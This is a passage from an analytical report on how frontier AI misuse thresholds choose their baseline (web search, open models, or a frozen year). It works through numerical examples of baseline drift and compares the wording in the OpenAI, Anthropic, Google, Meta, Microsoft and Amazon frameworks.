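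Stating the baseline would prevent some misleading comparisons. Two companies might each report an uplift of five points, one over web search and the other over the best open model, and a reader who saw only the figures would think the companies' models equally helpful to attackers. But "post-AI" could refer to several baselines, so a useful statement would name the baseline model, its version and the date. Disclosure also would not limit risk, since a company could choose the most lenient baseline and describe it accurately.

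Other researchers object to particular baselines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Google DeepMind a lower score for risk tolerance because its September 2025 framework allows comparisons with competitors to justify deployment. Williams and colleagues say that the industry should not accept such comparisons as best practice without significant analysis and public discussion. One reason they give is that a developer often lacks the information to judge a competitor's abilities and safeguards. This is less of a problem with open-weight models, which any developer with enough computing power can run and test.

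### Public tools as the baseline

A proposal from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), defines the baseline in more detail than the Berkeley paper. It defines "material uplift" as the increase in an adversary's capability over what other publicly available research or tools make possible. Its examples are standard internet search, open literature and community forums. Publicly available tools could include other AI models, but the study's control group had internet access through a traditional search engine.

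Gupta and colleagues also specify who takes part in the comparison. For biology, participants needed at least one college-level course in a related subject but could not have completed a degree or minor in the field. The scenarios involved weapons meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. These choices are as much a part of the baseline as the search engine, because without the model, complete beginners would probably have written worse plans and graduates better ones.

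The study measures two kinds of uplift. "Generative" uplift is the model's contribution to a plan that someone writes from scratch, and "revisionist" uplift is its contribution to improving an existing plan. One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Two other groups took part only on the first day, one writing plans without the model and the other writing them with it. To measure generative uplift, the researchers compared the plans written with the model to all the first-day plans written without it. To measure revisionist uplift, they compared the first group's plans before and after revision.

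The baseline for revision is weaker because nobody in this design revised a plan with a search engine alone. The measured improvement may therefore include gains people would have made anyway from a second day of work. Comparing against a fourth group that revised its plans without the model would show how much of the improvement came from the model.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, although plans written with the model's help sometimes earned expert-level ratings for their instructions. A threshold based on expert-level instructions could therefore stop a model that a threshold based on uplift over web search would allow. Gupta and colleagues, like Koessler and colleagues, want evaluators to set the criteria before the study and state the baseline explicitly.

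### Distance from the closed frontier

In 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of large models, published a framework by Tse and colleagues. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a planned open-weight release with existing tools and with closed models. The amount of scrutiny then depends on how the release compares with the most capable closed models.

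| Capability of the open-weight release | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Above the closed frontier | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Equal to the closed frontier | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below the closed frontier | Simplified tests and self-governance by industry and the open-model community |

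This concentrates effort on the releases most likely to give attackers something new. However, an attacker may get less help from a closed model than its ability would allow, because the company that runs it can refuse requests, monitor users and close accounts. An open-weight release with the same test scores could therefore add considerable risk once someone has removed its safeguards.

Tse and colleagues deal with part of this problem by setting a lower capability threshold for misuse for open-weight models than for closed ones, though they don't say how much lower. They would also assess a closed model as its provider runs it, with safeguards in place, and an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it after retraining. They reason that anyone can use the weights in any setting, and that skilled teams can remove the safeguards and republish the model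 for people who could not remove them themselves. A trial with novices should therefore use a modified version of the model if one is likely to circulate.

The threshold also depends on what a society can withstand. Tse and colleagues consider the setting in which people use a model, the people who might cause harm with it and the abilities it gives them, then weigh these against defences such as cybersecurity and checks on DNA orders. A model could therefore be acceptable in one society but not in another. This approach is difficult to apply to models with open weights, because they are available everywhere at once.

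Whether a developer may release a model depends on more than the comparison with the closed frontier. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A green model can have a full open release. A yellow one needs restrictions or a staged release, as with Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners evaluated before the company published the weights. If a model crosses a red line for a particular danger, the developer suspends the release. Because small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, developers should also periodically review whether the threshold is still appropriate.

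### Agreement and conflict

Raman et al. and Tse et al. agree that open weights call for a larger margin of safety, and that evaluators should test what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. They also warn, as do Williams et al. and Alaga and Chen, that risk can build up through a series of releases that each look acceptable.

The Berkeley tests and Tse and colleagues' proposal differ in how much weight they give to the existence of a more capable model. Suppose the best closed model raises novices' success at one stage of an attack by 60 points over web search, and a planned open-weight model raises it by 30. The Berkeley tests would classify the open-weight model as an intolerable risk because its uplift exceeds 25 points. Tse and colleagues might place it well below the closed frontier, where they recommend only simplified tests. Their red lines could still stop the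 release, but only if those tests revealed the danger. A model could also move from their top tier to their bottom one as closed models improve, while remaining just as useful to an attacker.

The two approaches would be easier to reconcile if evaluators used distance from the frontier only to decide which models to test first. A model that might exceed the Berkeley limits would then get a full uplift trial however far it trailed the closed models. This would raise costs for developers of less advanced models, which the lighter tier is meant to avoid.

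The proposals also differ in whether they use a no-AI baseline. Anterola and colleagues subtract the harm expected without AI, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from an estimate of risk without large language models. The Berkeley and Amazon proposals rely on trials with volunteers, so they compare people who have a model with people who have public sources. Koessler and colleagues suggest using limits on risk to help set limits on capability. Anyone who does this has to convert between baselines as well as units, because estimates of yearly harm and trial scores differ in both.

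## How an improving baseline loosens a threshold

A conversion between two baselines is valid only for the date it was made, because baselines that include AI models rise as the models improve. With this rise, known as baseline drift, a model must be more capable to cross a threshold, even if the threshold's wording stays the same.

### The drift formula

The earlier uplift formula used B for an attacker's resources under the baseline. Here B stands for the score people reach with those resources, and T for the uplift at which a model becomes too risky. A model crosses the threshold when the people using it reach this score:

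trigger = B + T

The trigger is the baseline score plus a fixed margin, so it rises by as many points as the baseline does. With a baseline score of 20 and a margin of 25, the trigger is 45. If better public tools raise the baseline score to 40, the trigger becomes 65. A model that raises people's scores to 50 would have crossed the threshold before the tools improved, but not after.

Thresholds expressed in other units rise at different rates as the baseline improves. If the limit is a doubling of the baseline score, the trigger rises two points for every point the baseline gains. Under the Berkeley test of whether novices move halfway to expert level, the trigger rises more slowly at first. In the earlier troubleshooting example, novices with web search scored 30 and specialists scored 60, which put the trigger at 45. If the novices' baseline rose to 40, the trigger would rise to 50, half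 as much as the baseline. Above a baseline of 40, the Berkeley requirement of at least a ten-point improvement sets the trigger, which then rises point for point with the baseline.

### A worked example

In this invented example, people with web search alone score 20 out of 100 on a test of attack planning, and the threshold is an uplift of 25 points. At the start, the best open model helps no more than web search does. With each new closed model, users score ten points higher than they would with the best open model, and open models catch up before the next release.

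| Release | Score with best open model | Score with new model | Uplift over internet search | Uplift over best open model | Trigger under the open-model baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 55 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 65 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 75 |
| 5 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 10 | 85 |
| 6 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 95 |
| 7 | 80 | 90 | 70 | 10 | 105 |

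If the baseline is internet search, the third release crosses the threshold, because its users score 50, which is 30 points more than the 20 they would score with search. No release crosses it when the baseline is the best open model. People using the sixth release score 80, four times what they would score with search, yet its developer can truthfully report an uplift of ten points, the same as for the first.

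Those ten points accurately measure what attackers would lose if the developer withheld the sixth model. They exclude the other 50 points of the gap between that model's users and people with web search, which no developer ever has to count under this baseline.

A developer can also reduce the marginal risk of each release by advancing at the same pace in smaller steps, as the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* points out. In the example, a single release that took users from 20 to 50 would cross the threshold. Three releases that each add ten points would also reach 50 but would not cross it, provided that each release enters the baseline before the next. A developer of open-weight models can ensure this, because its last release becomes part of the baseline as soon as people download it.

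The post also argues that risk grows faster with more developers, because if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. But misuse risks don't simply add up. If three companies each release a model that takes users from 30 to 40, an attacker who uses any one of them still scores about 40, unless the models work better in combination. The post acknowledges in a footnote that risks from several developers can overlap. But if the three companies publish open weights one after another, and each measures its model against the one before, the scores rise from 30 to 40, then 50, then 60. More developers can therefore speed up the drift by shortening the time between steps.

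### Rate of progress and lag

The uplift over open models stays at ten points in the example because the gap between closed and open models stays the same. If the best closed models gain r points a month, and open models reach the same level L months later, then:

uplift over the best open model ≈ r × L

A shorter lag between open and closed models loosens the threshold because it reduces the uplift over open models. Suppose closed models gain two points a month. If open models take five months to catch up, the uplift is ten points, and if the lag falls to three months, the uplift falls to six. The uplift would reach the threshold of 25 points only if the lag grew to twelve and a half months.

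Real lags may be well below that. Semafor reported in August 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Britain's AI Security Institute. At the invented rate of two points a month, this lag would give an uplift of 8 to 14 points. Closed models would have to gain 3.6 to 6.3 points a month for the uplift to reach 25 points.

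AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. When the lag shrinks, defenders have less time, and the next model can more easily stay below a threshold that measures uplift over open models.

The formula is only approximate because progress is uneven. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Evaluators using a moving baseline can detect such a jump if it is larger than T, but they miss the same progress when it is spread over several releases. If closed models stopped improving and open models caught up completely, the uplift would fall to zero, even though attackers could download a model as capable as any in existence.

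### The ceiling

On a scale that ends at 100, the threshold becomes impossible to cross once B exceeds 100 − T. In the example, this happens when the baseline score passes 75. By the seventh release, people with the best open model score 80, so a new model would have to raise their score to 105 to cross the threshold that is still in the developer's framework. A rule against doubling the baseline score stops working sooner, once the baseline passes 50.

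The ceiling's implications for safety depend on what the scale measures. If it measures the real chance that an attack succeeds, a baseline above 75% means that most of the danger already comes from attackers with free tools, so a limit on marginal risk has become irrelevant. If it measures scores on a written test, the questions may have become too easy to show differences between models.

Evaluators can replace an easy test with a harder one, but the old margin doesn't automatically carry over. Suppose people with the best open model score 30 on the new test and people with the latest closed model score 42. That 12-point uplift might represent more danger than a 25-point uplift on the old test. Someone therefore has to choose a new margin T, which gives a developer another chance to pick a lenient one. Under Koessler and colleagues' rule, evaluators should fix the new margin before they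 see how the latest model scores.

### Drift in internet search

An internet-only baseline looks stable in the table because the example assumes that web search never improves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that people use AI to write online content. Someone can therefore get help from AI without using a chatbot.

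Suppose a search engine starts putting AI answers at the top of its results, and people with web search now score 35 instead of 20. The trigger rises from 45 to 60. The third release, at 50, no longer crosses the threshold, and the fourth only just does. If the AI answers then stayed 20 points behind the newest model, the uplift would remain at 20 points and no later release would cross the threshold. The "internet search" baseline would then be moving like the open-model one, but with a longer lag.

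STREAM suggests that researchers may want to keep the control group away from certain search engines or websites. This makes it easier to exclude AI answers on the results page than AI-written web pages. A threshold based on internet search therefore needs a rule about AI features as well as a date.

### Gradual and sudden erosion

Williams and colleagues describe both slow and sudden drift among companies that compare their safeguards with competitors'. In the slow case, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic, several companies each relax their safeguards a little. Each may reasonably judge its own contribution to be small, and nobody notices the total. Williams and colleagues expect any public backlash to come later in this case than after a sudden change, although a visible incident could still draw attention to the trend.

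The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual form "risk creep", in which several models each add too little risk to cross a threshold for "net new" harm but together add a lot. The warning carries some weight because the Forum's members are AI companies, some of which use this kind of comparison. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases over successive releases can compound into substantial ones, even when each release's marginal risk looks acceptable.

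Increases in risk can compound from one release to the next. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack starts at 1%, each release raises it by a tenth of its current level, and a rule prohibits any release that adds more than half a percentage point. The first release adds 0.1 percentage points. The rule allows the first ten releases, which raise the chance to 2.6%. It first prohibits a release at the eighteenth, when the chance is already just over 5%. A rule that prohibited only relative increases of more than 20% would allow every release. This is another reason to measure increases in percentage points, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, though the limit in points still allows the risk to quintuple before it prohibits a release.

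A single developer can loosen the threshold suddenly. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible company sets the baseline for the industry and others lower their safeguards to avoid a competitive disadvantage. In the worked example, suppose that open models have reached 40 and a company is holding back a closed model that scores 75, an uplift of 35 points, because it is above the trigger of 65. Another developer then publishes the weights of a model that scores 70. The trigger immediately rises to 95, and the closed model's uplift falls to five points. The company could release it the same week without changing its policy.

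Stolen weights could have the same effect if the thieves published them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they warn that current security may not stop sophisticated attackers.

Williams and colleagues call the two paths possible or plausible and don't claim that either has already happened. Drift would also be hard to document from company policies alone because, unlike a rewrite of the framework, it doesn't change the text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends explicit limits on the probability and severity of harm, partly because outsiders can use them to notice when standards weaken. All twelve companies in that assessment scored below 25% on defining such limits.

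### Freezing the baseline

The simplest way to stop drift is to fix the baseline B at a past date. The Frontier Model Forum describes this approach but does not endorse it over the alternatives. In the worked example, fixing B at the original web-search score of 20 keeps the trigger at 45, so the third release crosses the threshold regardless of how much open models and search engines have improved.

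Once models in general score above 45, a threshold frozen at 45 no longer distinguishes between them. A new model that scores 50 is treated the same as one that scores 95, even if anyone can already download a model that scores 80. If crossing the threshold means a ban on release, developers have to withhold weak models that would give attackers nothing new. If it means applying a standard set of safeguards, the model that scores 95 gets no more protection than the one that scores 50.

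Several frozen levels can restore some of the distinction. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, each with a response specified in advance. To use invented cut-offs, a regulator could set tiers at 45, 65 and 85 points, each requiring stronger safeguards than the last. The third and fourth releases would fall into the first tier, the fifth and sixth into the second, and the seventh into the third. Models that scored above 85 would again all look alike, so the regulator would eventually have to add a tier or use a harder test.

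A limit on absolute risk also avoids drift, because it contains no baseline. Ziosi and colleagues give an example from American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit doesn't become easier for an aircraft maker to meet when a competitor's planes become less safe. The number of accidents can still grow, though, if people fly more hours. To use a limit like this, AI developers would need credible estimates of absolute risk.

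### Reporting two baselines

Raman and colleagues would not accept a comparison with other models on its own, so a developer following their advice would report uplift over both web search and the best open model. In the example, these figures would be 30 and 10 points for the third release, and 60 and 10 for the sixth. Readers could see that each release adds about the same amount to existing tools while the total uplift over web search keeps growing.

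*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends naming the type of baseline, but doing only that would be less informative. If readers learned that the sixth model added ten points "over a post-AI baseline", they couldn't tell how much uplift from earlier models the figure left out.

Reporting two figures instead of one requires an extra group of participants in the trial, and it doesn't settle whether a model crosses the threshold. If a model crosses when *either* figure reaches 25, the third release crosses, as it would with web search as the only baseline. If *both* figures have to reach 25, no release ever crosses, as with the open-model baseline alone. The web-search figure will almost always be the larger one, because people who have an open model as well as web search should do at least as well as people with web search alone. A policy that reports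 both figures without saying which one decides therefore still lacks a choice of baseline.

The second figure can still be useful in choosing the response. For example, a regulator could use uplift over web search to decide whether a model needs safeguards, and uplift over the best open model to decide whether withholding it would accomplish anything. The sixth release would then need safeguards, and the regulator would consider the ten-point figure when deciding whether to release it at all.

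### Capping cumulative uplift

As an illustration, a regulator could also cap the total contribution of successive releases. With a cap of 25 points, the first two releases in the example would use up 20, and the third would exceed the cap by bringing the total to 30.

Adding the three ten-point increases gives 30 points, the same as measuring against a frozen baseline (50 minus 20), because each release starts where the last one ended. If open models catch up only partly, adding the increases counts some progress twice. Suppose open models had reached only 25 before the second release. The second model, at 40, would have an uplift of 15 points and bring the running total to 25, although its users would be only 20 points above people with web search. Measuring the latest model directly against the original baseline avoids this error.

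The cap is distinctive because all developers would share it, but this is also its main difficulty. If one company's first two models used up 20 points, a second company would have only five left, however good its safeguards were. Someone would have to track the total used and decide who could use the remainder. Ziosi and colleagues list a related open problem, which is how to measure risk so that the results are comparable between developers and also reflect how risk accumulates across the industry.

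*marginal risk is bs* considers a limit on how fast a developer may add risk, though its author had seen nobody propose one. Models in the example gain two points a month, or 24 a year, so a limit of 25 points a year would never slow them. They would go from a score of 20 to the maximum of 100 in 40 months. A limit of 12 points a year would double that to 80 months. A rate limit gives defenders more time but doesn't cap the final level of risk.

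### Changing the date by public decision

A baseline could stay frozen until a public body decided to move its date. In the example, suppose a regulator updates the baseline after the fourth release, replacing the original web-search score with that of the best open model at that time, which is 50. The trigger rises from 45 to 75, so the fifth release, at 70, stays below it, and the sixth, at 80, crosses it.

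The regulator has loosened the threshold by 30 points, as much as drift would have over the same period, but a named body had to make the decision and defend it. The regulator could also have updated only part of the baseline. If cheaper laboratory equipment accounted for five of the 30 points and AI models for the other 25, it could have raised the trigger to 50 and left out AI's contribution.

This procedure is an illustration, but it resembles existing laws on which models count as advanced enough to regulate. As the Center for Data Innovation explains, the EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the definition changes automatically as those models improve. The Act also lets the European Commission decide to amend thresholds through a delegated act. California's SB 53 requires an annual reassessment.

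One drawback is that the threshold can become outdated between updates. It may then block models that add nothing to what attackers already have, or overlook a new way to misuse existing models. Raman and colleagues want safety margins large enough to last until the next calibration, allowing for cheaper computing power and wider access to models. Developers also have most reason to ask for a new baseline date when their next model is about to cross the threshold. Leaving the decision to them would make this pressure harder to resist. Raman and colleagues cite a survey by Uuk and colleagues in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

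Tightening a threshold later has little effect on open weights that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues say that if a developer reclassifies an open model as unacceptably risky after release, efforts to reduce the risk have to shift to the wider ecosystem.

### A lower trigger for open weights

Neither Tse and colleagues nor Raman and colleagues say how much stricter the limit should be for open-weight models. Suppose it is 15 points for open-weight models and 25 for closed ones. Adding these limits to the original web-search score of 20 gives triggers of 35 and 45. An open-weight model that scores 30 is then acceptable, but a model that scores 40 is acceptable only if it is closed.

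Lowering the limit doesn't prevent drift if the baseline keeps moving. When each new open-weight model scores ten points above the best existing one, each stays under a limit of 15 points, just as it stayed under 25. A limit of ten would block every release, including the first, whose users score only 30.

However, combining the lower trigger with a frozen baseline for open-weight models can slow the drift by limiting the open releases that cause it. If all developers complied, the best open model in the example would stay at 30. If closed models kept improving by ten points per release, their uplift over the best open model would grow from 10 points to 20 and then 30. The fourth closed release, at 60, would cross a 25-point threshold even with the open-model baseline. That baseline would then be nearly as strict as the original web-search baseline, which stopped the third release.

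Restricting open releases hurts people who rely on open weights. Bengio and colleagues note that open models let researchers with few resources study and build on advanced systems, and let users keep sensitive data on their own devices. Tse and colleagues suggest that staged releases and controlled access for vetted researchers could preserve many of these benefits. But controlled access offers less to users who can't qualify for it, and it depends on every capable developer taking part. If one developer published an open model that scored 70, the trigger for closed models under the open-model baseline would rise to 95. The developers who had complied would still be unable to release an open model that scored 40.

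## Baselines in company frameworks, codes and laws

Developers write most current misuse thresholds, so they choose most of the baselines. OpenAI and Anthropic have frozen the baselines for some of their weapons thresholds, but in different years. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare a new model with whatever is available at the time.

The table shows each company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, or its general rule for dangerous capabilities. The wording for the first three companies is from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Williams and colleagues collected the wording for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in October 2025.

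| Company | Version | Comparison | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2026 | "tools available in 2021" | Frozen |
| Anthropic, known weapons | July 2026 | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Unstated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | July 2026 | "the best AI models as of 2023" | Frozen |
| Google | April 2026 | "heightened risk of severe harm" | Unstated in the general rule |
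| Meta | February 2025 | "would not occur without this particular model" | Moving |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Current tools, including "currently available open-weights models" | Moving |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research or "existing tools, such as internet search" | Moving |

These comparisons determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company may make another comparison, possibly against a different baseline, when it later decides which safeguards the model needs.

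### OpenAI's 2021 baseline

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The baseline is what the same people could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

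The year 2021 is a good choice for a baseline nearly free of modern AI, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The baseline does include some modern AI, since OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, an early large language model, and DeepMind had published the code of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But it excludes the chatbots people use now, and will continue to do so however capable the free ones become.

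OpenAI uses different baselines for other dangers. According to the thresholds quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations, and "High" in AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineering assistant, relative to their 2024 baseline. Because "existing" has no date, the cyber threshold can shift over time, unlike the biological one. Once free tools have removed a bottleneck, a later model can't remove it again.

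In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework sorts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities into three tiers. The first covers models that give experts minor help, as well as models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", a baseline with no date. The second tier repeats the 2021 baseline.

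Because OpenAI's two tiers use different baselines, one model can fit both. Suppose novices score 20 out of 100 on a planning test with the tools of 2021, 45 with a current search engine that includes AI answers, and 50 with a new model. The five-point gain over current search seems to fit the first tier, while the 30-point gain over the tools of 2021 seems to fit the second. A cautious evaluator would apply the higher tier, but the tier definitions don't require this, and OpenAI describes the final decision as a holistic judgement.

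Some of OpenAI's tiers need no baseline. A model reaches the third cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It reaches the tier even if other models can do the same, though the test becomes harder to meet as defenders improve their systems.

The new framework did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when the new one appeared. OpenAI also applied the Preparedness Framework's thresholds when it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. "Critical" is the level above "High", which OpenAI had assigned to earlier models such as GPT-5.6-Sol.

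### Anthropic's changing baseline

Anthropic has rewritten its baseline several times. In the first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) measured the increase in misuse risk against "today's baseline level of risk" from sources such as search engines and textbooks. In the policy's summary table, Anthropic called this a "non-LLM baseline", meaning one without large language models.

The baseline could change over time. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic said it might relax its safeguards if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became more widely available. But it would not count information that had become available through other companies' language models, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom".

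The exclusion was necessary because Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe covered large-scale devastation that a model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Without the exclusion, Anthropic could have used this but-for test to argue that an attacker could have used someone else's model.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect that October. It compared what attackers could do with full access to the model to what they could do with "2023-level online resources". The hypothetical attackers had money and up to a year, but started without specialist expertise. Anthropic said it wanted to measure risk relative to 2023 to see how much risk the current generation of models was creating, but admitted that the comparison was hard to make in practice.

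The new wording added a date but removed the clear exclusion of language models. By the end of 2023, online resources included ChatGPT, Anthropic's own Claude 2 and the downloadable Llama 2. A strict reader could exclude these models because the stated purpose was to measure what AI had added, while a lenient reader could include them because they were online. The choice made only a modest difference at the time because those models were weak by later standards.

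In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, a model crossed this threshold if it could enable a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The lower threshold kept its 2023 baseline. The higher one specified the team's skills before and after the model's help, but not the tools the team had at the start. A team of new PhDs in 2025 might already have been using AI every day, and the threshold did not specify whether the baseline included that help.

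Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026. It dropped the 2023 comparison from the lower threshold, which now covered models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. The upper threshold covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Neither threshold specified a baseline for this help.

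### Claude Mythos Preview and the upper threshold

The missing baseline caused a problem two months later. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's published report on the model's tests and risks), Anthropic acknowledged that under "a very literal reading" this model and many others already gave significant help to the relevant actors by making them generally more productive. For example, a chatbot that saves a weapons scientist an hour a day on routine reading would count as significant help.

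Anthropic rejected that reading because it did not match the risks the policy was meant to address. It interpreted the threshold as a major change in what attackers could do, like the change that continuous access to a world-leading expert would bring, and concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it. It also stated a baseline that the policy lacked, measuring uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, "when AI models were much less capable".

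Anthropic described the uplift as relative to 2023, but part of its evidence came from comparisons that don't depend on a year. Specialists compared the model's scientific abilities with sources and experts of differing quality. In an uplift trial, biology PhD graduates constructed the same kinds of scenarios that specialists had used to assess the model. Anthropic also compared the model's ability to design biological sequences with that of top performers in the American labour market. This last comparison uses a human expert baseline and doesn't directly measure uplift.

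Anthropic had warned in the system card that it would probably revise the threshold, and it did so on May 26, saying the change was "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). In the July version of the policy, a model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. The model would have to enable a well-resourced team to design and deploy such a weapon when the team would otherwise have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

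A footnote to the word "otherwise" defines the baseline as a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Freezing the baseline there prevents a company from arguing that a new model adds nothing because last year's models had already replaced the specialists. The main text, however, refers to expertise that is "currently" the primary barrier. If AI removed that barrier, someone could argue that the description no longer applied, but the footnote is the better guide to what Anthropic intended.

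In the revised threshold, Anthropic requires a more specific and demanding ability than "significant help", but lowers the required damage from "far beyond" COVID-19 to comparable or worse. In later system cards, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell below the upper threshold, though much less clearly than earlier models, and thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding would be hard to reconcile with the February wording if significant help were enough. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, with some uncertainty, and described the test as whether the model functionally replaced rare expert talent.

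A critic could object that Anthropic redefined the threshold just as its models were approaching it, which Koessler and colleagues' rule about setting thresholds before assessing models is meant to prevent. In its favor, Anthropic disclosed the problem before changing the text, and a threshold that many existing models already met could not have distinguished the dangerous ones. If the February version had stated a baseline and a minimum size of uplift, Anthropic would have had less to reinterpret.

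The lower threshold still has no baseline in the July text. This has little effect on Anthropic's strongest models, because the company treats them as having the lower-level capability and applies the corresponding safeguards. It would matter more if Anthropic wanted to show that a smaller model did not need those safeguards. Evaluators might find that the model could "significantly help" compared with a 2023 search engine, but not compared with a current open model.

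### Freezing the baseline in different years

OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Anthropic's 2023 baseline would produce different results in the same trial. Suppose novices score 20 with the tools of 2021, 28 with the best AI models of 2023 and 50 with a new model. The uplift is 30 points over the 2021 baseline and 22 over the 2023 baseline, so a limit of 25 points would stop the model only under the 2021 baseline.

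The gap between the two frozen baselines stays at eight points. If a later model raises novices' scores to 80, the uplift is 60 points from one baseline year and 52 from the other, so the model crosses the limit under both. The exact year matters most for models near the threshold, while the choice between a frozen and a moving baseline matters more with each generation of models.

Naming a baseline year in a policy is also easier than recreating that year's conditions in a study. A tester can withhold chatbots from volunteers but can't easily give them the web as it was in 2021, with that year's search rankings, forum posts and documents. A company that uses current internet search instead has to estimate how much the web has changed, or accept that its control group may do better than the policy's baseline.

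### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels" and defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. It derives them from the main foreseeable ways a model could cause such harm, and each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. "Heightened" implies a comparison, but the general definition doesn't include a baseline.

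In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels", which cover significant risks at lower levels of capability and help it respond earlier. They do not define what counts as an increase in risk. Even if Google measured uplift against a world without generative AI, it could still consider other models when deciding whether to release a model that had crossed a level.

If Meta applies its wording literally, its baseline is the most lenient of the six companies'. Its thresholds concern models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Two equally capable models, like A and B in the earlier example, could each make an attack possible, and neither would meet the test.

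The order of release also matters. A model could be critical if it is the first to make an attack possible, but not if an equally capable model's weights are already public. Meta's own earlier open-weight models would count as alternatives. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, and an evaluator might read "this particular model" less strictly. Read literally, though, the definition rules out most models that have a close substitute.

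Microsoft's framework is more explicit. It includes an assessment of what a model adds to currently available tools and information, and it names open-weight models among them, so the baseline changes as new open models are released. This assessment helps determine whether the model has a dangerous capability and at what level. A strong open model could therefore keep a Microsoft model from crossing a threshold, in which case Microsoft would not have to consider how to adjust the model's safeguards.

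Besides this comparison, Microsoft's assessment covers safeguards and the social and institutional conditions that affect whether harm occurs, so a model that adds little to existing tools could still receive a high rating. In the wording that Williams and colleagues quote, Microsoft does not say how much weight it gives the comparison.

Amazon words its baseline the same way for weapons and cyberattacks. A model crosses the threshold if it could give people "material" uplift beyond other publicly available research or existing tools. The only example given is internet search. The word "existing" means the baseline changes as new tools come out, but it is unclear whether a downloadable AI model counts as an existing tool. If it does, Amazon's baseline is close to Microsoft's; otherwise, it is closer to the internet-only baseline that Amazon's researchers used with Nemesys Insights.

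### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

A company with a frozen baseline can still relax its safeguards because of what other developers do. OpenAI added a clause allowing this to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, a model that is "High" compared with the tools of 2021 keeps that classification, but OpenAI can require weaker safeguards for it.

In explaining the clause, OpenAI uses "baseline" in a different sense from the threshold. It says that another developer's release could "significantly increase the baseline risk" and so limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. The company thus measures capability against a fixed 2021 baseline, but measures the value of safeguards against the present level of risk, which changes whenever another developer releases a dangerous model.

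Anthropic had introduced a similar clause in October 2024, in a footnote to its rules on changing the policy. This clause was much broader than the exception in its 2023 policy, which had allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting government authorities.

| Condition | OpenAI, from April 2025 | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 |
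|---|---|---|
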